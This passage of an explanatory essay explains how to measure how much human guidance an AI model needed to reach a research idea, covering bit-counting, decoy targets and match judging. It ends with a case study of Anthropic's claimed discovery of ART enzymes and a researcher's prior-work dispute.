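The average in the theorem matters because a single run can be lucky. If one run needs 10 bits and another needs 20, the average of 2^−10 and 2^−20 is about 1 in 2,046, nearly all of it from the 10-bit run. Averaging the bit counts instead gives 15 bits, or 1 in 32,768, which is also a valid lower bound but a weaker one. Wen and colleagues note that a firm guarantee from a few runs needs an allowance for chance. Markov's inequality gives a simple one, which says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t. So an evaluator who makes one run and adds 10 bits to its total has at most a 1 in 1,024 risk of claiming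 too high a chance. This doesn't work if she makes several runs and reports only the one that needed the fewest bits.

### The link between compression and prediction

The number of bits of guidance in a run is also the length of a message that conveys the idea it produces. Suppose two people have the same generator and the same tape, and one wants to send the other an idea. She only has to send the guide's picks, because the recipient can rerun the generator with those picks and get the same idea.

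*Arithmetic coding* turns the picks into a short string of binary digits. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each possible answer, each as long as that answer's probability. It keeps the stretch for the picked answer, divides that in the same way for the next question, and so on. In the ResNet example, the last stretch is about 0.006 long, and nine binary digits can identify it. In general, the string is less than two bits longer than the information content of the picks.

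Ordinary text compression with a language model is a special case. The question at each step is "What is the next token?", the possible answers are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the guide picks the token that comes next in the text. The total number of bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the whole text, so a text that the model predicts well takes few bits to store. The bound is exact here because only one sequence of picks produces that text.

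Reaching an idea takes far fewer bits than reproducing a text about it. Wen and colleagues could compare the two only for GLM 5.3, the one model in their main test with openly available parameters. Encoding a summary of the target idea word for word took a median of 1,147 bits, whereas leading the model to an equivalent idea took 102.4. Part of this difference may come from the model's thinking between questions, which it could not do in the word-for-word test. The file-compression program gzip, which uses no knowledge of research, needed 5,712 bits for the same summaries.

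### Charging for second chances

The guide in these experiments can also return to an earlier question and try again. The generator then has no record of what happened after that question, so a rejected idea gives it no clue about the target.

Retries still have to be counted as guidance. If the guide could rerun the generator's thinking a thousand times after the same answer and keep the one run that produced something useful, that choice would supply about ten bits, even though the generator had received no new words. Wen and colleagues therefore count 0.07 bits for keeping the first attempt at a step, 5.32 for the second and 6.91 for the third. The ecologist who rewrites her prompt until the eleventh version works is making the same kind of choice, but she doesn't count the bits.

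### Leading a model to SkillNet

In one run, Anthropic's model Fable 5 was the generator and the target was SkillNet, a shared library of reusable skills for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks). Every run starts with a fixed tree of 3,035 research topics. The guide moves down the tree one branch at a time, and each available branch has equal probability. The guide then picks one of 11 types of contribution, such as a new method or a dataset, which adds 3.46 bits. After that, the generator writes its own questions.

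| Bits so far | What the generator had |
|---|---|
| 11.9 | The field: memory, retrieval and knowledge for language agents |
| 32.8 | A library of reusable skills |
| 48.2 | A shared hub to which many agents contribute, with a language model checking the skills |
| 62.0 | A "skill ontology", which organises the skills and the relations between them |
| 64.1 | A final idea that the judge accepted |

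The idea passed a lenient judge at 48.2 bits, and the strict judge accepted the final version, at 64.1 bits, in all three of its assessments. That version never used the name SkillNet and left out that the real system also builds skills from code on GitHub. At 64.1 bits, an unguided run would have had about a 1 in 20 billion billion chance of drawing the same answers, even though the model wrote every word of the final version and it reads like a competent proposal of the model's own.

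### The test on 87 papers

For the main test, Wen and colleagues used 87 deep-learning papers that topped the daily list between May and early September 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers. Claude Opus 5 summarised each paper's idea from its source text. Fable 5 was always the guide, and GPT-5.5 was the judge.

To screen out papers the models might already know, the researchers gave them each paper's title and asked for its problem, method and findings. They cut titles at the colon because subtitles often describe the idea. Another model compared the answers with the summary and scored them from 0 to 100. To set the threshold, the researchers tested Opus 5 on 849 papers from 2023 to 2026. Its average score fell from 87.9 on papers from November 2025 to 52.6 on those from December, so they excluded any paper on which a model scored 80 or more.

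Like any recall test, this screen can miss an idea that a model has learned, and the published scores are for Fable 5, whereas the test used Fable 5.1. The later papers in the test needed no more bits of guidance than the earlier ones, which is somewhat reassuring because contamination would tend to reduce the bits needed for the earlier ones.

The more lenient of the two judges, called *Directional*, accepts an idea that addresses the same problem as the original, makes the same type of contribution, and is about as sensible. The strict judge, called *Essence*, also requires the idea to share the original's central object of research and the mechanism that defines it.

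One target paper, DelTA, is about finding which tokens in a model's long answer deserve credit when the answer is right. With 21.6 bits of guidance, Opus 5 passed the Directional judge by proposing to restart the answer from several points and see how often each restart succeeded, which is a reasonable idea but not the paper's. At 46.4 bits, it passed the Essence judge with a quite different proposal, which compares the change each token would make to the model with the changes that successful and failed answers would make. Reporting only the 21.6-bit figure would credit the model with an idea it had not yet reached.

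Under the Essence judge, the median guidance needed was 69.9 bits for Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Opus 5 and 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra. These differences are too small to rank the three, since two runs of Opus 5 on the same 40 other papers gave medians of 72.4 and 77.5 bits. The gap between these three and GLM 5.3, at 102.4 bits, is real, and so is the difference on harder papers. To cover 80 percent of the papers, Fable 5.1 needed 104.3 bits, Astra 111.0 and Opus 5 141.3.

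The researchers also combined the three leading models into an ensemble that picks one of them at random at the start of each unguided run. On any paper, the ensemble needs at most 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) more guidance than the best of the three. For a paper on turning written specifications into small neural networks, Fable 5.1 needed 72.8 bits, Opus 5 needed 141.3 and Astra needed 40.2, so the ensemble needed about 41.8. The ensemble's median over all the papers was 55.8 bits, which raises the bound to about 18,000 times that of the best single model. Some of this gain comes from having more than one try, because combining two runs of Opus 5 also lowered its median slightly.

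About a fifth of the 435 runs never reached an idea that the Essence judge accepted. Each run had a budget of $50 for the generator and $15 each for the guide and the judge, so some of these might have succeeded with more money. The medians include all the failed runs as infinite values.

### Where the bits went

Opus 5 passed the Essence judge on 74 papers, at a mean cost of 72.19 bits.

| What the bits paid for | Mean bits |
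|---|---|
| The field | 11.61 |
| The type of contribution | 3.46 |
| Missing keywords, without letter hints | 23.95 |
| Missing keywords, with letter hints | 19.75 |
| Other multiple-choice answers | 4.57 |
| Corrections to the draft | 0.67 |
| Submitting an idea | 3.33 |
| Retries | 2.54 |
| Switching to the strict judge | 2.32 |

Keywords accounted for about 60 percent of the total. To find one, the generator lists 16 kinds of concept that might be missing, the guide picks a kind, and the generator lists 64 candidate phrases. If none is right, the guide can reveal the first two letters, which would use 9.4 bits if all 676 possible pairs were equally likely. The generator then proposes phrases that begin with those letters.

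The fifth of keyword selections that needed letters took 45 percent of the keyword bits. In these cases, the right concept was not among the generator's 64 guesses, but the generator could produce the phrase once it had the opening letters. The model often seems to have learned the concept without generating it as a candidate. Gick and Holyoak's students had similar trouble with the fortress story.

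The field and the type of contribution together took about 15 bits of guidance. An ordinary test reveals much of this information when it states the problem. If a prompt supplied all of it without counting it as guidance, the bound on the chance of success would rise by a factor of about 34,000. Evaluators who compare bit counts between tests therefore have to check that the opening prompts reveal the same amount of information.

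### What 70 bits means

Guidance of 70 bits corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 10^21, which is too small to check by running the generator unguided and counting successes. Even the run that passed the Essence judge with the least guidance used 30.7 bits, or about 1 in 1.7 billion. The bounds therefore depend on the proof and on the software following the protocol. The software checked every set of probabilities and logged every event.

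The true chance may be much higher than the bound, because the guide finds only one path to the idea and there may be many others. Changing the procedure can also reveal a path that needs fewer bits. When Wen and colleagues let Astra submit eight ideas with probabilities instead of a single idea, the median guidance it needed under the Directional judge fell from 63.7 to 53.1 bits on the 40 development papers. This raised the bound about 1,500 times with the same model. The number of bits therefore measures a model together with the way it asks questions.

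A result of 70 bits measures how unlikely the model is to propose one particular idea, which is different from how rarely it has good ideas. Suppose every proposal a model makes is excellent, and its proposals are spread evenly over 2^70 ideas. Leading it to any one of them takes 70 bits. Suppose a second model has an excellent idea only once in 1,024 attempts, and its excellent ideas are spread evenly over 2^60 possibilities. Leading it to one of those also takes 70 bits, 10 to rule out the bad ideas and 60 to pick out the right good one. The first model would still be far more useful to work with, because nearly all of the second model's proposals would waste your time.

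Comparing models on the same targets is more informative than comparing them on different ones. GLM 5.3 had a median Directional cost of 53.4 bits on the development papers, compared with 100.6 for GLM 5.2. Both come from the same base model and differ only in their later training, so much of the improvement is probably in how the newer model uses what it knows, though it may also have become better at writing useful questions and probabilities.

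### Limits of the method

Language models wrote the summaries, chose the answers and judged the ideas. Opus 5 summarised papers whose ideas it then had to reach as a generator, and the guide, Fable 5, came from the same family as Fable 5.1. The choice of guide seems to matter little, at least for Opus 5. Its median on the development papers was 45.0 bits with Fable 5 as the guide and 44.9 with Opus 5 itself. Some accepted ideas were vaguely worded, but the researchers noticed no worse attempts to get past the judge. The proof takes the judge's verdict as given, so if the judge is too generous, the bound holds for something less than the target idea.

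The *scaffold*, the fixed set of instructions and question types around the generator, came from trial and error. Wen and colleagues call it heuristic and expect a better one to reduce the number of bits needed. Unlike a typical research agent, the generators also could not use tools freely.

The figures for the Essence judge have a more technical weakness. When an idea passes the Directional judge, the generator receives this result as a hint and changes its approach. The researchers count the hint as about two bits, based on an analysis of a slightly different generator that switches at a random time. The bound applies to that generator, and nobody has shown that the original has a similar chance of success.

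The targets were all popular papers in one field. The method works best when a paper has one central idea. The technical report on the model Kimi K3 combined many new techniques, and none of the five generators reached even its general direction.

Most importantly for research, Priced Guidance doesn't test whether a model can identify which ideas work. A generator that produces the right idea once in 10^21 attempts would still have to pick it out from the others, which the guide did in the experiments. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a separate question for future work.

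### Why an ordinary conversation has no price

An evaluator can't reliably work out how many bits each question supplied in an ordinary conversation after it has ended, because the number depends on what else she could have asked, and the transcript contains only what she did ask. When the ecologist asked whether timing might matter, she may have been choosing between timing and quantity, which would make the hint worth about one bit, or among sixteen things that can go wrong with a food supply, which would make it worth four. If she lists the alternatives afterwards, she can make the number as small as she likes by keeping the list short or by giving timing a high probability.

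Language models can calculate how likely a text is, so they could be used to measure guidance. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) defines the human contribution to a text as the share of its information that the person's input accounts for. If a text contains 100 bits of information when a model calculates its likelihood without the input, and 40 bits with it, the human contribution is 60 percent.

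This score is easy to inflate. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) asked models to write news articles from a title and to include eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11. With one model, these articles scored as more human than articles for which a person had supplied the key ideas. A code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so it counts as almost entirely human even though it adds nothing to the article. Another model's articles averaged 85 percent human when scored with the full prompt and 15 percent when scored with the codes removed from the prompt.

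The score could be wrong in either direction for the ecologist's conversation. If she had pasted in her birds' ring numbers and the model had repeated them, she would appear to have contributed much of the answer. She might appear to have contributed very little of a long explanation if she had added only the word "light". Priced Guidance avoids this problem. If the guide picked useless codes from a list, the picks would add to the bit count, and the bound would be weaker but still true.

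A transcript also doesn't show who wrote the prompt, which the user may have copied from another model. Amin and colleagues prove that, if such copying is possible, any method that uses only the transcript must be wrong by at least half of the contribution in question in the worst case. They conclude that claims about human contribution need records of how the text was produced.

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, also argues against dividing the credit into percentages. A percentage has no stable meaning unless whoever assigns it specifies what is being measured, and the contributions may depend on each other. For example, a person may restate a problem in a way that lets the AI prove a lemma, which then lets the person finish the proof. The paper recommends describing what the people and the AI each did. For a conversation that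 is already over, the ecologist can do the same by publishing all of it and describing her help in words.

### Pricing hints in a small test

She can price the hints in a new conversation, as long as the alternatives and their probabilities are on record before she gives each one. She does not need Wen and colleagues' software, and could follow these rules:

1. Write the opening prompt as if for a test without hints, because the price covers only the help that comes after it.
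2. Have the model write each question, its possible answers and their probabilities. Include "none of these", check that the probabilities add up to one, and save the list before choosing.
3. Reply with the number of an answer and nothing else.
4. Let the model decide when to submit its final idea, or make "submit now" one of the priced answers.
5. If the idea is wrong, end the run. To try again from an earlier question, restore a copy of the conversation from that point and charge for the retry at rates set in advance.
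6. Have someone else judge the final idea several times, and add the cost of any rejections.
7. Report every run. A failed run counts as zero in the average of 2^−K.

A run on the songbird might look like this:

| The model's question | Answer picked | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of cause is it? | Food | 0.25 | 2 |
| What is wrong with the food? | It comes at the wrong time | 0.125 | 3 |
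| What has shifted the insects' timing? | Artificial light | 0.0625 | 4 |

If the judge accepts the final idea in half of the assessments, that adds one more bit, for a total of 10 bits, or a 1 in 1,024 chance. Unlike the figures for the 87 papers, this one is practical to check. The ecologist can let a random number generator pick the answers in 5,000 fresh runs, and if her guided run was typical, she should see about five successes or more.

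The model has to write the possible answers itself because a list written by the ecologist could reveal the idea. If she included "artificial light" among four possible causes, the model would get a hint before she picked one. A list written by someone who didn't know the target, such as the fixed tree of research topics, is also safe.

This allows something closer to a normal conversation. A colleague who hasn't heard the ecologist's idea could write 16 general follow-up questions in advance, such as "Could the timing be wrong?" and "What else could have that effect?", and give each the same probability. The ecologist would choose one after each of the model's answers, and each choice would count as four bits of guidance. She would still be leading the model, as she did in her first conversation, but she could now report how much of the way to her idea she had led it.

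## Counting attempts and judging the match

The ecologist could ask only the question from the bird survey, without hints, and still give the model too much credit. She might ask it many times and report only the one answer that worked, or she might accept an answer that merely resembles her idea. Checking the transcript for leading questions would not reveal either mistake.

### Twenty attempts

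Suppose the model has a 5 percent chance of giving her explanation each time it gets the question in a fresh conversation. It misses with probability 0.95, so it misses 20 times in a row with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Her explanation therefore has about a 64 percent chance of appearing at least once in 20 tries. In general, an idea with probability p per answer appears at least once in n independent answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

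| Chance per answer | At least once in 5 | At least once in 20 | At least once in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

If a researcher reports only that the model came up with her explanation, readers can't tell whether it does so nearly every time or once in a hundred attempts. By picking the matching answer out of 20, she also supplies up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, just as she would by praising one item in a list.

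The formula applies to one idea at a time. Suppose a model always finds one of 20 target ideas and never finds the other 19. Its match rate is 5 percent after one attempt at each, and more attempts don't raise it.

Language models tend to repeat themselves. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. They listed the titles of its earlier ideas in the prompt and told it not to repeat them, but only about 5 percent of the ideas were left after they removed duplicates. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared more than 90,000 proposals by six newer models with the papers that researchers in the same fields later published. Even with sets of proposals up to 17 times larger, the proposals' agreement with the human papers levelled off well below the agreement among the human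 papers themselves.

### Who picked out the answer

If the ecologist reads 20 answers and recognises street lighting in one of them, she has learned that the model can produce the idea, but not that it would have pursued it. A colleague who had never thought of street lighting would read the same 20 answers and have no reason to start with that one.

She can test this by having a fresh copy of the model read all 20 answers in random order and choose one to investigate, before anyone compares the answers with her idea. She then reports how often her idea appears among the 20 and how often the model chooses it. If it appears once, a random pick would find it 5 percent of the time.

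In the 2025 dispute, one commenter on LessWrong argued that recognising an insight matters as much as generating it. A random word generator will eventually produce an insight, just as a stopped clock is right twice a day, but neither is reliable. The commenter accepted that language models had produced some scientific insights, but said the important question was whether a model could both generate and recognise them by itself, at least as often as human scientists do. In a discussion of the essay *LLM Daydreaming*, another commenter set a lower standard, asking only that a model produce insights "at least semi-reliably".

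The stopped clock is useless because checking it requires a working clock, but some ideas are much easier to check than to find. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of containing the right idea, finding it takes 20 attempts on average. If a computer can check each answer in a second, even a model with no judgment will produce the idea in about 20 seconds. FunSearch worked this way, since a program could test every cap set that the model's code produced. If the ecologist needs a season of fieldwork for each check, finding the idea with the same model would take her about 20 years.

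Automatic checking has limits even in mathematics. A program can confirm a proof, but somebody has to decide which statement is worth proving, and it can't confirm that a new theory will be useful.

For ideas like the ecologist's, a model needs some ability to choose. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this ability with AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart, and includes only scores that the researchers were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would prefer the higher-scored proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6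 Sol were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the study can't rank the models and barely distinguishes the best one from chance. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong also objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on 74 pairs whose proposals came from different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. In the ecologist's test, a model choosing among its own 20 explanations for the bird's decline is always comparing answers to the same question.

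Other tests find that models choose imperfectly. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), models chose between two options at decision points in long research and engineering tasks. An answer counted only if the model chose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 percent. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), models predicted which of two published methods had done better on a particular benchmark. GPT-5 was right 61.1 percent of the time, but a small 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.1 percent after training on about 10,600 such pairs. Models can evidently learn to choose better, at least in fields that keep a record of which ideas worked.

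### What counts as a match

The ecologist's idea has three parts: street lighting is the cause, it makes the insects emerge too early, and the chicks hatch after the food has gone. An answer that street lights keep the birds awake matches only the first part. If the model answers that "urban conditions disrupt the timing of the food supply", it includes the timing but doesn't identify the cause, which could just as well be warm city air.

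Before reading any answers, the researcher should write down which parts an answer must contain, with examples of answers that just pass and just fail. After reading 20 answers, she will be tempted to accept both kinds. Wen and colleagues used two judges and showed that an answer can pass a lenient criterion and fail a strict one.

Zhong and colleagues found a good way to stop easy matches from adding up. They divided each idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Each part has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match a similar human paper on that part. For example, a match on the type of contribution would count for 0.32 if 80 percent of papers matched on it, while a match on the research plan would count for 4.32 if only 5 percent did.

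On this measure, the models' proposals reached about 18 percent of the human level. They agreed with human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. The human papers covered only 11 to 14 percent of one another's weighted parts, so the models' scores would look like almost total failure without the human comparison.

When a program judges the matches, it is easy to overlook how much the result depends on the similarity threshold. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared 200 ideas written by a Llama model with 27,589 later AI papers. The program gave almost any two texts in the field a similarity between 0.91 and 0.98. At a threshold of 0.93, nearly every idea matched some paper. Raising the threshold to 0.96 lowered the match rate to 81 percent for ideas written after the model had received related papers to read, and to 42 percent for ideas written without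 them.

Jiang chose the 0.96 threshold after seeing results at different thresholds, partly because it separated the two groups well. The group with the papers scored higher at every threshold tested, so that finding is more reliable than the size of the gap. The match rates are also doubtful because the later papers began in June 2023, but the model's training data ran to December of that year. One of the matches that Jiang presents as a success was with IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that came out in August 2023, so it may have been in the training data.

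Vague answers can mislead judges. Jiang found "grand but vague" ideas that impressed a model judge but matched no paper, including a framework for cooperation among AI agents that scored 8 out of 10. A judge who asks whether an answer *could* mean the target will accept almost anything broad enough. A judge can instead ask which other ideas the answer would fit equally well. If it fits five different explanations of the bird's decline, it hasn't identified any of them.

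The judges should also not know which answers are the model's. The ecologist can ask colleagues to answer the survey question too, and mix their answers with the model's. In a similar study in 2024, Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite human and model ideas in the same style, and one of the researchers checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small trial, experts then guessed the source correctly only half the time. If the judge is a language model, it should not be the one under test. Chen and colleagues followed this rule in their bibliography study.

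### Decoy targets

Even careful judges accept some wrong answers, and each retry adds another chance of a false match. If a judge accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, a batch of 20 answers from a model that never has the idea will still contain at least one false match 64 percent of the time.

An evaluator can estimate the rate of chance matches with *decoy targets*, which are ideas of the same kind as the real target. The ecologist might ask nine other ornithologists to explain the decline in writing, in about as much detail as she did. One of them might suggest that traffic noise drowns out the chicks' begging calls. The judges then compare every answer with all ten explanations, without knowing which is the ecologist's.

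Suppose 12 of 200 answers match her explanation. If each decoy matches two on average, the model gives her idea more often than comparable ones. If each decoy matches 11, her 12 matches are little evidence of that. If her explanation and nine decoys were equally likely, hers would come first by luck one time in ten, so she would need 19 decoys to reduce that to one in 20. The decoys also have to be about as unusual as her idea, because the model will name a common explanation, such as cats, every time.

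Decoys can match often because the judges are too generous or because the model lists many explanations. Rereading some of the accepted answers should show which. If those answers state her idea, the model has generated it, but nothing in them ranks it above the other explanations.

Jiang reports no decoy match rate, so readers can't tell how many of the 81 percent would have matched one of the 27,589 papers by chance. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, come closer to providing a chance baseline by reporting success as a multiple of chance. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring building blocks and trained a system to rank combinations of them. A version that used only data from before 2025 recovered combinations from 2025 papers 35.9 times as often as random picking would, while selecting less than 1 percent of the possible combinations.

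The multiple is necessary because 273 blocks can form about 3.35 million combinations of three. Even 1 percent of those would be more than 33,000 guesses, and some would succeed by luck. For strictly novel combinations, the multiple was much smaller (3.24), even when the ranking favoured directions that few existing researchers were in a position to propose. Random combinations are also easier to beat than good decoys because many make no sense.

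### Answers that miss the target

Some of the model's other explanations may be better than the ecologist's, and she could ask experts to rate them. In the best-known study of this kind, Si and colleagues (2024) recruited 49 researchers to write ideas about language models and 79 to review ideas without knowing who or what had written them. The reviewers rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas as more novel than the experts'. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used an older model.

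A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from that study. New reviewers then rated the finished projects. The model ideas' average score for effectiveness fell from 6.0 to 4.1 out of 10, while the human ideas' score stayed at about 4.8. The model ideas' scores also fell significantly more on novelty, excitement and overall quality. They finished slightly lower than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers had evidently overrated the model's ideas when they had only written descriptions to judge.

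An idea that looks new to reviewers may also come from someone else's work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts found that 24 percent copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit, and the original researchers confirmed this. Including cases where the original researchers could not be reached raises the figure to 36 percent. The confirmed cases included two of the four example proposals published by Si and colleagues in 2024. The automatic plagiarism check used in producing such proposals had removed only about 1 percent of them.

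A model wrote all 50 documents, so the study can't show whether models borrow more than people do. Experts who looked for borrowing in human papers would find some too. A fairer comparison would include human proposals and give the experts the same instructions for both.

In IdeaTaste, expert reviewers who didn't know the source of the proposals gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared. This suggests that misses are usually not good ideas that people have overlooked. Some will be, but the ecologist would need a literature search and some fieldwork to find them.

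### The numbers to report

For her own test, she can give the essential numbers in a small table:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 fresh conversations with one answer each |
| Selection rule | A fresh copy of the model chose one answer from each group of 20 |
| Match rate | 12 of 200 answers, in 7 of the 10 groups; the model chose a matching answer in 1 group |
| Decoy match rate | An average of 2 of 200 answers for each of 19 decoys |

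These results would show that the model can reach her idea from the plain question, and that it does so more often than it reaches comparable ideas. They would be little evidence that it can recognize the idea as good, since picking one answer at random from each of the ten groups would find at least one match nearly half the time. The count has to include pilot runs and colleagues' attempts, because leaving out failures raises the match rate without improving the model.

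## Judging a claimed discovery from its record

The ecologist can report her attempts and decoys because she designed a test. Most claims that a model discovered something come from people who were trying to make a discovery, so nobody sealed a target beforehand or ran the question again without hints. Readers get an announcement, perhaps a paper, and sometimes part of a transcript. They can still learn a lot from these by asking where each part of the idea came from.

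### Five questions

1. Who chose the problem, and from how many? A problem from a public list that is older than the model is safest, because nobody picked it to suit the model. If a company tried 500 problems and announced the one that worked, readers need to know about the other 499.
2. What materials and examples did the model get? These include reading lists, file names and samples of a good answer. In the co-scientist case, the most revealing item was a paper that the team had supplied as background.
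3. How many human messages followed, and what did they say? "Continue" and "try it with an outside force" are one message each, but only the second narrows the search. A record with a single message can also mislead, if that message was the twelfth draft.
4. Who noticed that the result mattered? If the model wrote forty findings and a specialist picked one, the specialist did part of the work.
5. Could the idea have reached the model earlier? It might have come from the training data, a search tool, the memory of another conversation, or a colleague who had heard a talk and then wrote the prompt.

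Announcements tend to stress the third question, because a short, vague prompt sounds impressive. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collected several such claims in *How much has discovery accelerated?* In one, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that a generic prompt can hide expertise that people used to choose the problem, train the model or verify the solution.

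The fourth question matters more in some fields than in others. METR also quotes Anthropic's report that engineers without security training asked a model overnight for ways to break into software and had a working one by morning. Anyone can tell whether a break-in works, but a person or a model has to recognise that an odd stretch of virus DNA is worth a second look.

### Anthropic's reverse transcriptases

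On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that has been adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs, and their function is still unknown.

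Anthropic's scientists chose the field. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, paraphrases their instruction as a request to search public databases for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases. The paraphrase includes the type of enzyme but no hint of viruses or repeats. Goel also notes that earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme in a jumbo phage, an unusually large virus that infects bacteria, so the claim of novelty rests on the array and the partner gene's protein.

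The scientists also gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, according to the Irish Times report *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, which first appeared in the New York Times. The scientists did not describe their exact prompts. An agent would learn little from five ordinary bacterial enzymes beyond what a reverse transcriptase looks like. But if some of the five came from jumbo phages, or lay beside repeats of their own, they would point towards the answer.

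The people choosing the examples knew the subject very well. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. This doesn't show that they led the model to ARTs, but "high-level direction" from such a group could include a lot of knowledge about where to look.

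About 950 agents worked for 21 hours on more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases. They produced some 3,500 candidates and shortlisted 20. One agent noticed repeats in the raw DNA, counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for an earlier description. It then filed a report for the scientists, who found through experiments that the array of repeats produces a series of short RNAs.

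On Anthropic's account, an agent was the first to notice that the result might matter. Picking one candidate out of 3,500 equally likely ones takes about 11.8 bits of information. The agents supplied about 7.5 bits by cutting the list to 20. If people then picked ARTs for the laboratory, they supplied at most the other 4.3. People may have supplied less, because the agent's enthusiastic report would have made that choice easier. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, who also spoke to CNN, considered it a real shift that the agents had used their own judgement about what was interesting. He added that most of the work lies in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

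These figures cover only the last stage, so they leave out whatever the five examples contributed and any earlier searches that Anthropic ran with different instructions. Anthropic could easily have published more. A month earlier, its *Claude accelerates protein design* (2026) linked the initial prompt and reported successes on 14 of the 15 targets tried.

### Mestre's claim

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He had found the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons". They had not published their findings. But they had used Claude regularly for three years, and Mestre had shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the systems.

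Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the ART system. It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It said Claude's key contribution was finding the array and the associated protein. Mestre answered that his group had found these more than a year earlier.

Both sides could be right, because an unpublished discovery is new to nearly everyone and a second group can honestly make the same discovery. Mestre said the important question was whether the model had reasoned its way to the result or had been guided there by his work.

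Anthropic reported that its AI had independently retrieved data from a 2022 experiment on the RNA in a microbe infected by jumbo phages, and found high levels of the array's RNA. Mestre's strongest evidence is that his group had analysed the same data a year before and had told Claude what they found. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that seemed to show Claude was extensively involved in his research.

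The coincidence is less surprising than it first looks, because the enzymes exist in nature and any two successful searches must find the same ones. Anyone who then wanted to know whether a jumbo phage uses its repeats would look for measurements of jumbo-phage RNA. Mestre conceded that "everyone in the field is doing more or less the same things". But he also pointed out that jumbotrons are rare and that their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence, so he doubted that the agents could have found them so quickly.

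Information about the enzymes could also have reached Claude by routes other than Mestre's conversations with it. A company he had advised filed a patent in 2023 covering a number of reverse transcriptases, including his. Patent applications usually become public after 18 months, so the enzymes may have been in the training data legitimately. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that his group had been talking with Mestre about the systems for years and that many people knew of them. Anthropic's denial about transcripts, even if true, does not rule out these routes.

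By October Mestre had partly backed away from his first suspicion. He told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work, and he now thought it more plausible that the search had involved "considerably more prior scientific knowledge and human direction" than the announcement implied. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

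| Evidence | Suggests a leak or a lead | Suggests the agents found it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts, the five examples and any earlier runs | The examples share ARTs' unusual features | The examples are ones that any textbook would give |
| New runs with examples chosen by an outsider | ARTs drop off the shortlist | ARTs keep appearing on it |
| An outside auditor's search of the training data | Mestre's drafts or his distinctive wording turn up | Only published sources turn up |
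| The same search by a model trained before his group found the repeats | The older model passes over them | The older model flags them too |
| The full log of the agent that made the report | It looks for repeats in jumbo phages from the start | It meets the repeats while reading raw DNA |

The prompts and examples should come first, because Anthropic could publish them in an afternoon and they bear directly on the explanation Mestre now prefers. The new runs would be the most informative, because they would show how often the agents find ARTs. An older model's failure would be ambiguous, because that model might simply be worse at biology. The log is also limited as evidence, because a model that had learned about the repeats in training might find them interesting without writing down why.

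None of this evidence was public in early October. There was no direct evidence that Mestre's conversations had reached the model, and the amount of human direction was unknown. Anthropic edited its announcement on 7 October, so anyone who relies on its exact wording should keep a dated copy.
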